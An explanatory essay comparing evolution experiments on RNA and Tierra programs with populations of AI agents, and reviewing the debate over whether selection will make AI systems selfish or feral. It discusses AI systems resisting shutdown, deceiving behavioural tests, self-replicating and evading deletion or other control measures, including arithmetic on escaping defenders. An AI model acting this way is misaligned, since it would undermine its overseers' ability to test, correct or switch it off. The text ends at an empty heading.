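# Do results on unintelligent replicators carry over to populations of reasoning AI agents?

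## What evolution experiments on simple replicators found

A replicator is anything that leaves copies and whose features affect how many copies it leaves. Genes, viruses and some computer programs are replicators. The definition includes replicators that copy themselves and ones that depend on outside machinery. A variant's fitness is the average number of copies it leaves per round of copying.

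In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out what became the standard conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), the differences must affect how many copies they leave (differential fitness), and copies must resemble their originals (heredity). These conditions are not limited to living things, and they do not specify where the variation comes from or who controls the copying.

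When the conditions hold, small advantages compound. If one variant has fitness a, another has fitness b, and copying is exact, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of (a/b)ᵗ over t rounds. A variant with a ten per cent advantage that starts equal in number to its rival outnumbers it by more than 1,000 to 1 after 74 rounds.

Since the 1960s, researchers have watched evolution in replicators far simpler than any cell, mostly RNA molecules and short self-copying programs. Their experiments support three findings: fast copiers outcompete slow ones, parasites appear, and parasites can keep a population diverse. All three depend on conditions that the experimenters set up, which matter when applying the findings to artificial intelligence (AI).

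### Speed: RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a single strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and an enzyme called a replicase copies it. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put Qβ RNA into a test tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA. They let copying run for 20 minutes, then moved 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture into another tube that held fresh replicase and building blocks but no RNA. They made 74 such transfers.

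The virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the replicase when it lives inside a bacterium. It needed neither in the tube, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and there was no cell to infect. The review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* explains that copying errors and accidental deletions supplied the variation. Infectious RNA stopped appearing after the fourth transfer. By the ninth, Mills and colleagues found no molecules of the original size. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its genome, though it kept the sequence that the replicase must recognise to copy it.

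The final variant produced 2.6 times as much RNA as the original in the same time. Since each molecule was only 17 per cent as long, this meant about 15 times as many new molecules. The researchers had expected the shrinkage, because shorter chains take less time to finish. The 2.6-fold gain was less predictable, and they took it as a sign that the variant also worked more efficiently with the enzyme.

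The transfer schedule favored RNA that replicated quickly. Each transfer carried over about a twelfth of the mixture, so a variant had to multiply more than twelvefold between transfers to maintain its numbers. Mills and colleagues then shortened the incubation from 20 minutes to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5. The original RNA took about six minutes to reach its full rate of synthesis, longer than the five-minute incubation, while the final variant took a minute and a half.

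Other conditions favoured other traits. When Spiegelman's group repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying, the RNA had three small mutations and greater resistance to the chemical after 25 rounds. Faster copying does not always mean higher fitness. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* (Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2023) reports that separate RNA genes evolved into a single linked molecule, although longer molecules copy more slowly. In theory, linkage helps because separate genes can end up in different halves when a cell-like compartment divides, whereas linked genes stay together. Selection therefore favours the variant that leaves the most copies under the given conditions, which in Spiegelman's original experiment was the fastest copier.

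The RNA in the 1967 experiment was "self-duplicating" only in a loose sense, since a supplied enzyme did the copying, as *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out. A molecule could lose its replicase gene and still be copied because the experimenters kept adding replicase. Where replicators have to make the replicase themselves, the same deletion produces a parasite.

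### Parasites: programs in a simulated computer

A parasite is a replicator whose copying uses machinery or resources that others supply. The best-known artificial example comes from Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built to study evolution. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a memory of about 60,000 instructions in which short programs take turns using the processor and copy themselves. Once the memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting programs, broadly the oldest and most error-prone first. Mutations are random changes to single bits. Ray wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, and left it to multiply.

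Parasites typically emerged within the first few million instructions of a run, and a single mutation was enough to produce one. Tierran programs locate parts of themselves by searching for short marker patterns. If one particular bit flips, the marker for the start of the ancestor's copying routine becomes identical to the marker for the end of the program. The mutant measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45. Its offspring has no copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra only prevents programs from overwriting one another, not from executing one another's code. The offspring is therefore a parasite, which can reproduce by using the copying routine of a complete program if one is close by in memory.

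The parasites are smaller and quicker than their hosts and compete with them for memory and processor time, but do not damage them directly. The parasites cannot take over completely, because they fail to reproduce when hosts become scarce. The two populations rise and fall in cycles.

In longer runs, some programs with 79 instructions evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance. Hyperparasites, which exploit parasites, appeared next. One had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. When a parasite executes this program's copying routine, the routine never returns control to the parasite. It loads the hyperparasite's location and size into the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyperparasite.

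Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Programs 61 instructions long then spread through this population. They could reproduce only beside similar programs, with each passing execution to the next. Eventually, 27-instruction cheaters appeared that sat between two of these programs and captured execution as it passed from one to the other.

Ray designed the rules that made these roles possible, though not the roles themselves. The 45-instruction mutant could copy itself only because Tierra let programs execute their neighbours' code. The advantage of small size also depended on how Ray divided processor time, which could favour small programs, large programs or neither. He studied the ecology in detail only in runs that favoured small ones. In neutral runs, programs stayed close to the ancestral size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed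 instructions, then jumped to lengths of about 400 to 800 instructions. In one run that favoured large programs, they grew beyond 23,000 instructions.

Tierra also illustrates the difference between two processes that are often both called "evolution". Sorting is a change in the shares of variants that already exist, and it can happen within a few rounds. Cumulative adaptation is the build-up of new complex features over many rounds of variation and selection. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* gives two examples of cumulative adaptation. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles to copy itself, while the ancestor needed 839. Another program, found at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of the ancestor's one, a technique programmers call "unrolling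 the loop".

### Diversity: populations with parasites in them

Ray tested whether parasites change how many types of program survive when faster copiers can displace slower ones. He filled Tierra with self-copying programs of 20 different sizes and switched mutation off so that no new types could appear. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. Ray compared the parasite to a keystone species, whose presence allows many others to persist. This is a single comparison in one artificial world, and exploitation can also reduce diversity. After the hyperparasites eliminated the parasites, the population became more uniform.

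Better evidence comes from an RNA experiment in Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*. Here the replicators had to provide their own copying enzyme, Qβ replicase. The RNA carried the gene for the enzyme, and the team supplied the cell machinery to translate it. The replicators sat in tiny water droplets suspended in oil. In each round, the team let copying run for five hours, diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones, and stirred hard so that droplets merged and split. The full series ran for 240 rounds, including 120 covered in earlier studies.

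The experiment began with one type of RNA. Accidental deletions soon produced parasites, short molecules that had lost the replicase gene but kept the end sequences that the enzyme recognises. By the end there were five lineages, each made up of a variant and everything copied from it. Three were hosts, which made the enzyme, and two were parasites, which did not. Until about round 190, the hosts' shares swung between undetectable and nearly the whole population. All five lineages persisted over the last 50 or so rounds.

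The team then measured which enzyme copied which RNA. One host (host 2) made an enzyme that copied all five types. One parasite was a specialist that relied on host 2 alone, while the other was a generalist that all three hosts' enzymes copied. Host 1 was fairly resistant to the specialist and host 2 to the generalist, and neither had the better defence against both.

To see whether these relationships could explain the coexistence, Mizuuchi and colleagues simulated them. Within each droplet, the amount xᵢ of RNA type i changes at the rate

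dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (Σⱼ kᵢⱼ xⱼ) · (1 − Σⱼ xⱼ / C)

where kᵢⱼ is how well the enzyme from type j copies type i, and C is the number of molecules a droplet can support. The bracket with the k terms adds up all the copying help available to type i. The last bracket slows growth as the droplet fills. In the simulation, four of the five types persisted and host 3 died out, and the same thing happened when the team restarted the laboratory experiment with one purified representative of each lineage.

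Removing one type from the simulation tended to make another die out. Without the specialist parasite, host 2 outcompeted host 1. When the generalist was removed instead, host 1 outcompeted host 2, and the specialist died out with host 2, which it depended on. Each parasite therefore held back the host that would otherwise have won. This is the most direct support for the third finding, but it is partly theoretical. Laboratory experiments confirmed that the specialist dies out without host 2, but attempts to remove either parasite failed because the parasites quickly reappeared.

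Two additional runs also ended with several hosts and parasites coexisting, through different mutations. Both branched off from the main experiment about a third of the way in, so they share its early history. The droplets probably helped them coexist by stopping parasites from reaching every host at once. A follow-up, *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, used simulations to compare small networks of hosts and parasites. One host with one parasite, or two hosts with one parasite, could persist under a wider range of copying rates than the other combinations tested. So parasites can sustain diversity when hosts differ in what they resist and something limits the parasites' spread.

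### What the simple replicators lacked

In all these systems, changes arose without regard to their effects. A deletion in Qβ RNA was as likely to remove something essential as something useless, and selection acted only afterwards, on the results. No molecule or program could foresee the later effects of a change, so if a change lowered fitness at once, selection acted against it like any other harmful change, even if it would have raised fitness after fifty rounds.

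Cooperation evolved in the 61-instruction programs that relayed execution and in the host RNA whose enzyme copied every other type. It was a physical or computational side effect of how those replicators were built. They did not communicate in any useful sense and could not make agreements. A Tierran program, for example, could neither promise to pass execution along nor refuse to deal with a neighbour that had cheated before.

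The experiments differed in how far people steered them. Spiegelman's group chose the selection criterion and kept tightening it, whereas Ray mostly let competition run. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry draw a similar distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, which the philosopher Maarten Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. The replicators could not choose how they were selected in either experiment.

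### AI agents and their copies

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and developers can then store the weights in a file. Loading that file onto suitable chips produces a running instance of the model. An AI agent is a running model that pursues a task over many steps, using some form of memory and tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

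A copy of an agent is another running instance of the same weights. Copies start out identical, then diverge in their memories and their context, meaning the text and data each is working with. An RNA population generates new variants whenever its enzyme makes copying mistakes, but ordinary file copying is so reliable that a population of AI copies gets new weights only when someone trains or alters a model.

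Large populations of such copies already exist. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 autonomous agents, directed by its mathematicians and running on an unreleased model, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures, which show that the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started and sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 270 per agent. Many more such runs are possible, since the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

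Agents that all run on the same weights don't meet Lewontin's condition of variation at the level of the weights, even if there are ten thousand of them. Developers introduce variation when they release new models, modify old ones or give agents different instructions, and people create differences in fitness when they run some of these versions more than others. So Lewontin's conditions can hold for AI systems. It is harder to tell whether selection among these systems would produce fast copiers, parasites and diversity, given that they differ from RNA and Tierran programs in four ways.

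Parasites in Tierra multiplied until they ran short of hosts, and then their population crashed. A reasoning agent can estimate what will happen if it or a rival copies quickly or exploits a shared resource. If it foresaw a crash, it might hold back, or it might equally move sooner to secure its share.

Engineers, and increasingly AI systems, choose changes to AI agents by predicting their effects. This directed variation can achieve in one step what blind mutation would need many rounds to achieve, if it could at all. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, notes that an advanced AI might design a successor that has little in common with it, which would make the change introduced between generations a much larger part of the Price equation, the standard formula for how a population's average traits change. Agents can also exchange messages and divide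 up work, as the Navier–Stokes run showed, and they may be able to make agreements.

Hosts 1 and 2 coexisted because they resisted different parasites. Copies of one AI model have no such inherited differences. They may cooperate more easily, since each has good evidence of how the others will reason, but an attack that works on one may work on nearly all of them.

**Owners choose which agents run.** Somebody pays for the chips and electricity that agents need. Willison estimated that the output of OpenAI's whole effort, which also covered several other problems, would cost $15 million at a released model's public prices. Harris therefore treats an AI's fitness as the computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. In this respect an AI agent resembles Spiegelman's RNA, which multiplied only as long as somebody supplied the enzyme. But Spiegelman's group selected only for speed,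 while the owner of an AI system can select for accuracy, price or obedience, or switch the system off.

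## The dispute over whether AI systems evolve by natural selection

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that people need not fear AI systems as they might fear a rival species. *The Selfish Machine*, an online essay, quotes his reasoning that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues instead that natural selection will shape AI development and will tend to produce selfish systems. The dispute that followed is about what counts as natural selection and who controls the copying.

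### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish AIs

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and individuals adapt models to different purposes, which supplies variation. Developers reuse earlier weights, designs and training data, so new systems resemble old ones. Hendrycks also counts imitation of a rival's product as heredity, because the Price equation requires only that successive versions be similar. Fitness differs because people adopt some systems more than others. bturtel finds all three conditions in existing language models in *Darwin's LLMs*. Fitness differs, for example, among the models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where downloads range from none to millions per model.

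This step is sound, but little follows from it alone, because a market can meet Lewontin's conditions without producing anything that acts to preserve itself. Web browsers are one of Hendrycks's own examples of evolution outside biology. Google's Chrome spread because it had features that users wanted, while Internet Explorer declined and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome. For a time users could not remove Internet Explorer, but only because Microsoft had decided to prevent it.

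The argument therefore depends on the next premise, that selection usually favours selfishness. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish in this sense. So does an AI that helps similar AIs but not people, since similar AIs carry much of the same information.

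Hendrycks describes several ways in which selfish systems could spread. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent will generally do better because it has more options. If one AI is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that removing it would disrupt the business, the entangled one will probably last longer. An AI that merely appears useful can also spread if its users cannot tell the difference. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could pass in minutes, which would give selection many rounds to act.

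Hendrycks cites chess programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned by playing millions of games against itself, became far stronger, but its decisions are harder to explain. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but the resulting program is not selfish, and it is no harder to switch off than Deep Blue was.

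Selection can also produce cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the known mechanisms would protect people. One is kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same hereditary information. The standard condition is

r · b > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both measured in copies left, and r is how closely the two are related. (Hendrycks's text has the inequality the wrong way round, but the argument needs the standard form.) Between an AI and a person r is close to zero, so almost no benefit is large enough. Between exact copies r is 1, and helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Kin selection would therefore make AIs favour one another.

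Reciprocity gives someone a reason to help others only if they expect enough in return. Hendrycks expects it to fail between people and AIs that far surpass them, because people would have little to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for the same reason. Group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, would favour mixed groups of people and AIs only if the people added something that an all-AI group lacked.

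Hendrycks also doubts that more intelligent AIs would become kinder through moral reasoning. That would happen only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs act on them. All three conditions might hold, but Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to stake humanity's future on them.

These arguments are strong if people are just one more party in the competition. But while people control the chips, they have a lot to offer an AI, since they decide whether it runs at all. Reciprocity and group selection fail only once people have lost most of that control, which is the outcome the argument is meant to predict. Hendrycks describes a feedback loop in which selfish AIs take some control from people, and the loss of control allows more selfishness. Competing owners' choices would still have to start that loop.

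### Two meanings of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions. They object that these conditions are only a minimum, and that processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian.

They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of "Darwinian spaces", which arranges evolving populations along several dimensions. In the clearest, or paradigmatic, cases, copying is reliable but not perfect, variation is abundant, small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Marginal cases lack some of these properties. For example, empires grow at different rates but have no clearly defined offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

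AI development is far from a paradigm case of natural selection in several respects. Engineers can replace a whole design at once instead of adjusting it slightly. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors, so a new model can inherit features from many lineages. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight. Engineers understand their systems well enough, though far from perfectly, to predict what some changes will do.

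Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". They argue that AI development is natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but that it is the paradigmatic kind that tends to produce selfish creatures. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, since dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of puppies, yet it has not made dogs ruthless towards their owners. Boudry and Friederich grant that a domesticated animal's genes are "selfish" in the technical sense that they spread because of their effects, but it does not follow that the animal is selfish.

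Hendrycks partly answers this charge. He argues that once Lewontin's conditions hold, the remaining question is how intense selection will be, and that rapid adaptation, many variants and fierce competition would all make it more intense. But the intensity of selection does not determine which traits it favors. A breeder who keeps one puppy in a hundred is selecting very intensely, and may be selecting for docility. The charge therefore succeeds against the general inference from selection to selfishness, but not against Hendrycks's particular mechanisms, because a company might prefer the agent that avoids getting caught. Whether companies do prefer such agents depends on markets and cannot be inferred from Lewontin's conditions.

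The idea that evolution becomes less Darwinian as it becomes more directed also needs care, because it combines how variation arises with who controls copying, and either can change without the other. The systems in this dispute and in the earlier experiments cover all four combinations.

| | People control copying | Nobody controls copying |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind variation** | Spiegelman's RNA | Tierra, once a run had begun |
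| **Directed variation** | AI models that companies develop and sell | AI agents that redesign and copy themselves without supervision |

Boudry and Friederich say that large designed leaps make evolution less Darwinian, whether people or self-improving AIs make them. They are right about the variation, but an AI that designs its own successors outside anyone's control would be even further from paradigmatic Darwinism than a commercial chatbot, and much more dangerous. That distance is therefore reassuring only while people also control the copying.

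*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) offers more precise terms for how variation arises. It uses "Darwinian" only for selection among existing models or agents, "Lamarckian" for cases where later systems inherit improvements that earlier ones learned, and "agent-directed" for cases where agents themselves decide how to divide their effort when searching for improvements. All three can operate at once, and the terms don't specify who decides what gets copied.

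### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich compare present AI development to the domestication of animals and plants. Selection takes place, but it is done by people who can foresee some of its results and who select for traits they want, which may include obedience and lack of aggression. Competition between companies does not change this by itself, since a product can beat its rivals by being pleasant to use. In a later essay, Boudry argues that companies, regulators and consumers all push for helpful and obedient systems, to the point where AI models become annoyingly cautious and flattering.

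Boudry and Friederich discuss nuclear energy and aviation as precedents for dangerous technologies that developed in competitive markets. Hendrycks also uses aviation but draws a different lesson. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over about two decades, under a regulator that must approve new aircraft before they enter service. Airlines and manufacturers competed throughout, so competition need not erode safety. The example is much weaker evidence about an industry without such a regulator. Hendrycks notes that aviation rules were "written in blood", after accidents.

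Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry challenged the comparison with domestication in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, they ask when AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution and what would follow. They distinguish breeder settings, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem settings, where selection arises from open competition and human control erodes. Like Boudry and Friederich, they consider the ecosystem setting more dangerous. Their evidence includes digital evolution experiments such as Tierra.

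They also think that the breeder setting is less safe for AI than for animals. Farmers selected for traits such as milk or fur, which had little effect on their ability to control the animals, but developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving or evading the people in charge. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an article from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts this selection for cognitive ability with thousands of years of breeding that made animals easier to control.

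Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example refutes the idea that more ability always means less control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so even a perfect one has no opportunity to resist its owner, while an agent that writes software and uses the internet has many.

The disagreement is about whether, among the versions of an AI system that developers choose between, the more capable ones tend to be harder to control. Selection for ability reduces control only if they do. Developers can also select for both traits at once, as breeders of guard dogs select for strength and obedience. They would then give up some performance whenever the most capable version was not controllable enough, and competition determines how much they can give up. Müller and colleagues assume a substantial trade-off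 between ability and control, whereas Boudry cites a trend towards better scores on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Boudry also holds that a desire for dominance must come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. This leaves out the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources because both help it achieve the goal. Boudry considers this argument weak and speculative, while Boudry and Friederich put it outside the scope of their paper. If it is correct, a carefully bred AI could resist being switched off without any history of selection for survival.

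### Many breeders, and effects that nobody chose

A company may select its models for docility, but others can select for different traits afterwards. Müller and colleagues point out, in passages that Boudry quotes, that anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Platforms may then favour versions that hold users' attention or get past content filters, and attackers may favour versions that are good at attacking. Müller and colleagues see this as more like ecology than husbandry, since later selection could bring back traits that the original developer had bred out.

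Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different preferences produced medieval crops and the older dog breeds without central coordination. Varied preferences should also make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type. Boudry compares attackers and attention-seeking platforms to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive, and argues that the harm is real but comes from human intentions.

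This reply answers the claim that decentralised copying is already an ecosystem setting. It does less to show that decentralised copying is safe, because a model selected for evading filters evades them equally well whether or not a person wanted it to. The domestication argument also relies on breeders' foresight, yet Boudry says that the people who shaped crops and dogs often did so unconsciously. Similarly, a user who keeps returning to the most flattering chatbot helps select for flattery without wanting flattery as such, and perhaps without noticing it.

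The engineer Eric Drexler and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen disagree about how much such unchosen selection matters. Drexler argues that selection in AI acts on parts and training methods, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. For example, when a company retires a model, it may reuse the training data and much of the design in the next one. Resisting retirement would not help those parts spread, and might discourage the company from reusing them. On this view, AI systems are under pressure to be useful sources of parts, and a survival instinct would give them no advantage.

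Ellen claims, on the contrary, that selection also acts on side effects that no designer of an AI system tracks. Hendrycks's hard-to-remove AI is a simple example. Systems that are hard to switch off can outlast others even if nobody wants them to have that trait.

Both claims can be true of the same industry, because outlasting others is only sorting, and cumulative adaptation also requires the side effect to pass to successors. A company may find a system hard to remove because it is connected to payroll, but a replacement does not automatically inherit those connections. If the system is hard to remove because its style makes users dependent on it, the replacement may inherit that trait when developers train it on the old system's conversations. Drexler's point rules out many routes to an evolved survival instinct, but not those where an untracked effect gets into the material that developers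 reuse.

### Whether imperfect control breeds resistance

Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI to select for the ability to escape, just as antibiotics select for resistance when the bacteria that survive a drug leave resistant descendants. Boudry agrees that this would make feral AI very hard to eradicate.

Simple arithmetic shows when the lesson applies. Suppose each copy of a self-spreading agent makes k new copies per round, the old copies stop running, and defenders delete a fraction d of the new ones. The agent's fitness is then k(1 − d). If k is 20 and defenders delete 99 per cent, fitness is 0.2 and the population quickly dies out. A variant that makes just as many copies but loses only 90 per cent of them has a fitness of 2, so it doubles every round while the original disappears.

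Control must hold the fitness of every variant below 1, but it does not have to be perfect, as Müller and colleagues suggest. In this example, deleting more than 95 per cent of each variant's copies would be enough. People eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. Boudry mentions that it is the only human infectious disease they have eradicated, which shows how seldom control has been good enough.

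Resistance also requires variation. Bacteria mutate as they multiply, whereas ordinary file copying produces identical agents, so there is no resistant variant for removal to favour. But someone could release modified versions, or an agent could rewrite its own instructions and tools. An agent that understood why defenders were catching its copies could look for a way round them without waiting for a chance mutation. The comparison with antibiotics may therefore overstate the danger from agents that copy themselves exactly and understate the danger from agents that can redesign themselves.

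### Testing and deception

Boudry objected to the April paper in an essay, a version of which Quillette published in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a PNAS commentary in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in control. Breeders of complex AI systems have to judge them mainly by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

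If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 30,000 clean tests, a system might still fail once in 10,000 tasks, or 1,000 times in ten million. This bound assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during emissions tests. If an AI can likewise recognise a test, more tests of the same kind will not help much. Hendrycks therefore recommends inspecting the internal workings of AI systems as well as their behaviour.

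The two sides also disagree about deceptive behaviour in existing language models. Müller and colleagues cited it as a reason to doubt that breeders can tell which systems are safe. Boudry attributes it largely to training on human writing, since a model placed in a story about a rogue AI continues the story. Showing that deception had evolved would require evidence that deceptive models had outcompeted honest ones over many generations and passed the trait on. Boudry expects the opposite, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people.

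In their reply, Müller and colleagues leave open whether deception evolved or emerged from training. They argue that either way it gives an AI leverage over people, which could help it gain other abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Boudry is right on the narrower point that deceptive behaviour alone is no evidence of a history of natural selection. But the claim that companies select against deception holds only for the deception they detect. Retraining could make models more honest, or it could leave behind the models that deceive less obviously. Hendrycks similarly argues that societies have punished cheats for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because many cheats behave well when watched.

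### How near the ecosystem setting is

Hendrycks, Boudry, Friederich and the PNAS paper all describe uncontrolled reproduction and competition among advanced AI systems as dangerous, but they disagree about how close this is and how bad it would be. Boudry and Friederich wrote in 2025 that superintelligent AIs which "go feral" could gravely threaten human societies. Boudry has since said that self-replicating AI agents should probably be illegal, and that some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or through malice.

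Müller and colleagues believe that current research is moving towards the ecosystem setting. They cite, among other examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents, though Boudry notes that its designers still choose the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce. In their reply, they also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible. Self-copying removes one obstacle, but a feral population would also need computing power that nobody cuts off, and heritable differences before it could adapt.

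The April paper warned of a possible "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues accepted the difference but said their point was that people already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes. On that reading, the comparison is an argument for early regulation and doesn't indicate how soon an AI outbreak might come.

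A letter to PNAS proposes a way to make the question of nearness more measurable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

- it can create new instances of itself;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or retraining itself;
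- something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, a market or success at evading controls;
- it has access to outside resources such as web browsers and cloud computers.

A deployment can have several of these properties without being feral. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent revise its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. The method gives the agent variation and persistence, but not control over its own copying. Two of their proposed thresholds prohibit autonomous acquisition of cloud computing and unsupervised self-deployment. The other four are requirements, such as running agents in isolated environments and keeping independent logs of high-risk tool use. They do not say how much variation, or how many rounds of copying, would make a system dangerous. Still, the list replaces a disagreement about intuitions with features that an auditor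 could check.

If some AIs did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, the argument goes, and predators rarely eat all their prey. This restraint depends on need. Tierra's parasites needed their hosts, whereas the small programs that took over Ray's parasite-free run had no need of the programs they displaced. Feral AIs would resemble the parasites only for as long as they depended on people to maintain their chips and power supply. The HUN-REN article stresses competition instead: AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert resources that people need. Boudry concedes that humans hunted several large animals to extinction, but expects feral AIs to face capable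 AI opponents, which those animals did not have.

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle rather than to a forecast. The principle holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Boudry supports their proposed safeguards against self-replicating AI, so the principle adds little there. It matters more for their broadest recommendation, that the reproduction of AI systems stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Such a strict rule would also restrict the hobbyists and companies who now copy and modify public models, so its cost-effectiveness depends on how likely their copying is to lead to an ecosystem that nobody controls.

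## Mathematical models of selection among designed variants

Hendrycks and his critics argue about which traits selection will favour in AI systems, mostly without calculating how fast a trait would spread. George Price published a general formula for this in 1970. He was studying gene frequencies, but the formula holds regardless of why offspring differ from their parents, so it applies to designed variants as well as to mutants.

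### The Price equation

Take any measurable trait of an agent, such as its speed or its honesty. Each variant has a trait value z and a fitness f, and a bar over a letter marks the population average. From one round of copying to the next, the average trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(f / f̄, z) + E*[z′ − z]

Here z′ is the average trait value among a variant's offspring, and E* is an average over variants, weighted by how many offspring each leaves.

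The covariance, which is the selection term, is the average across agents of relative fitness times trait value, minus the product of the two separate averages. It is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative when they leave fewer. The other term, the transmission term, covers every way offspring differ from their parents, including copying errors and deliberate redesign.

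Suppose half the agents in a population are fast and leave 3 copies each, while the other half are slow and leave 1. Mean fitness is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5. Let z be 1 for a fast agent and 0 for a slow one, so that its mean, z̄, is the share of fast agents. The average of relative fitness times z is 0.75, and the product of their separate averages is 0.5, so their covariance is 0.25. If copying is exact, the transmission term is zero and the fast share rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

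Redesign can speed this up. If the owners of the slow agents upgrade all their new copies to the fast design, the transmission term is also 0.25 and every agent is fast after one round. If a fault instead turned a third of the fast agents' copies into slow ones, the transmission term would be −0.25, and the fast share would stay at 50 per cent despite strong selection for speed.

If all the agents are identical, each has a relative fitness of 1 and the covariance between trait and fitness is zero, however many copies they leave. Differences in instructions or memory create a covariance if they affect how often people run an agent, but the effect lasts only if new copies inherit those differences.

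Ronald Fisher had already described a special case in 1930, which biologists call the fundamental theorem of natural selection. If the trait is fitness itself and copying is exact, then

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness cannot fall. In the example, the variance is 1, and mean fitness rises from 2 to 2.5. It rises by only 0.3 in the next round, because most agents are now fast and the variance has shrunk. It stops rising at 3, the fitness of the best variant present at the start. Selection among exact copies can therefore make the best variant more common, but it cannot produce a better one.

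### What cumulative adaptation requires

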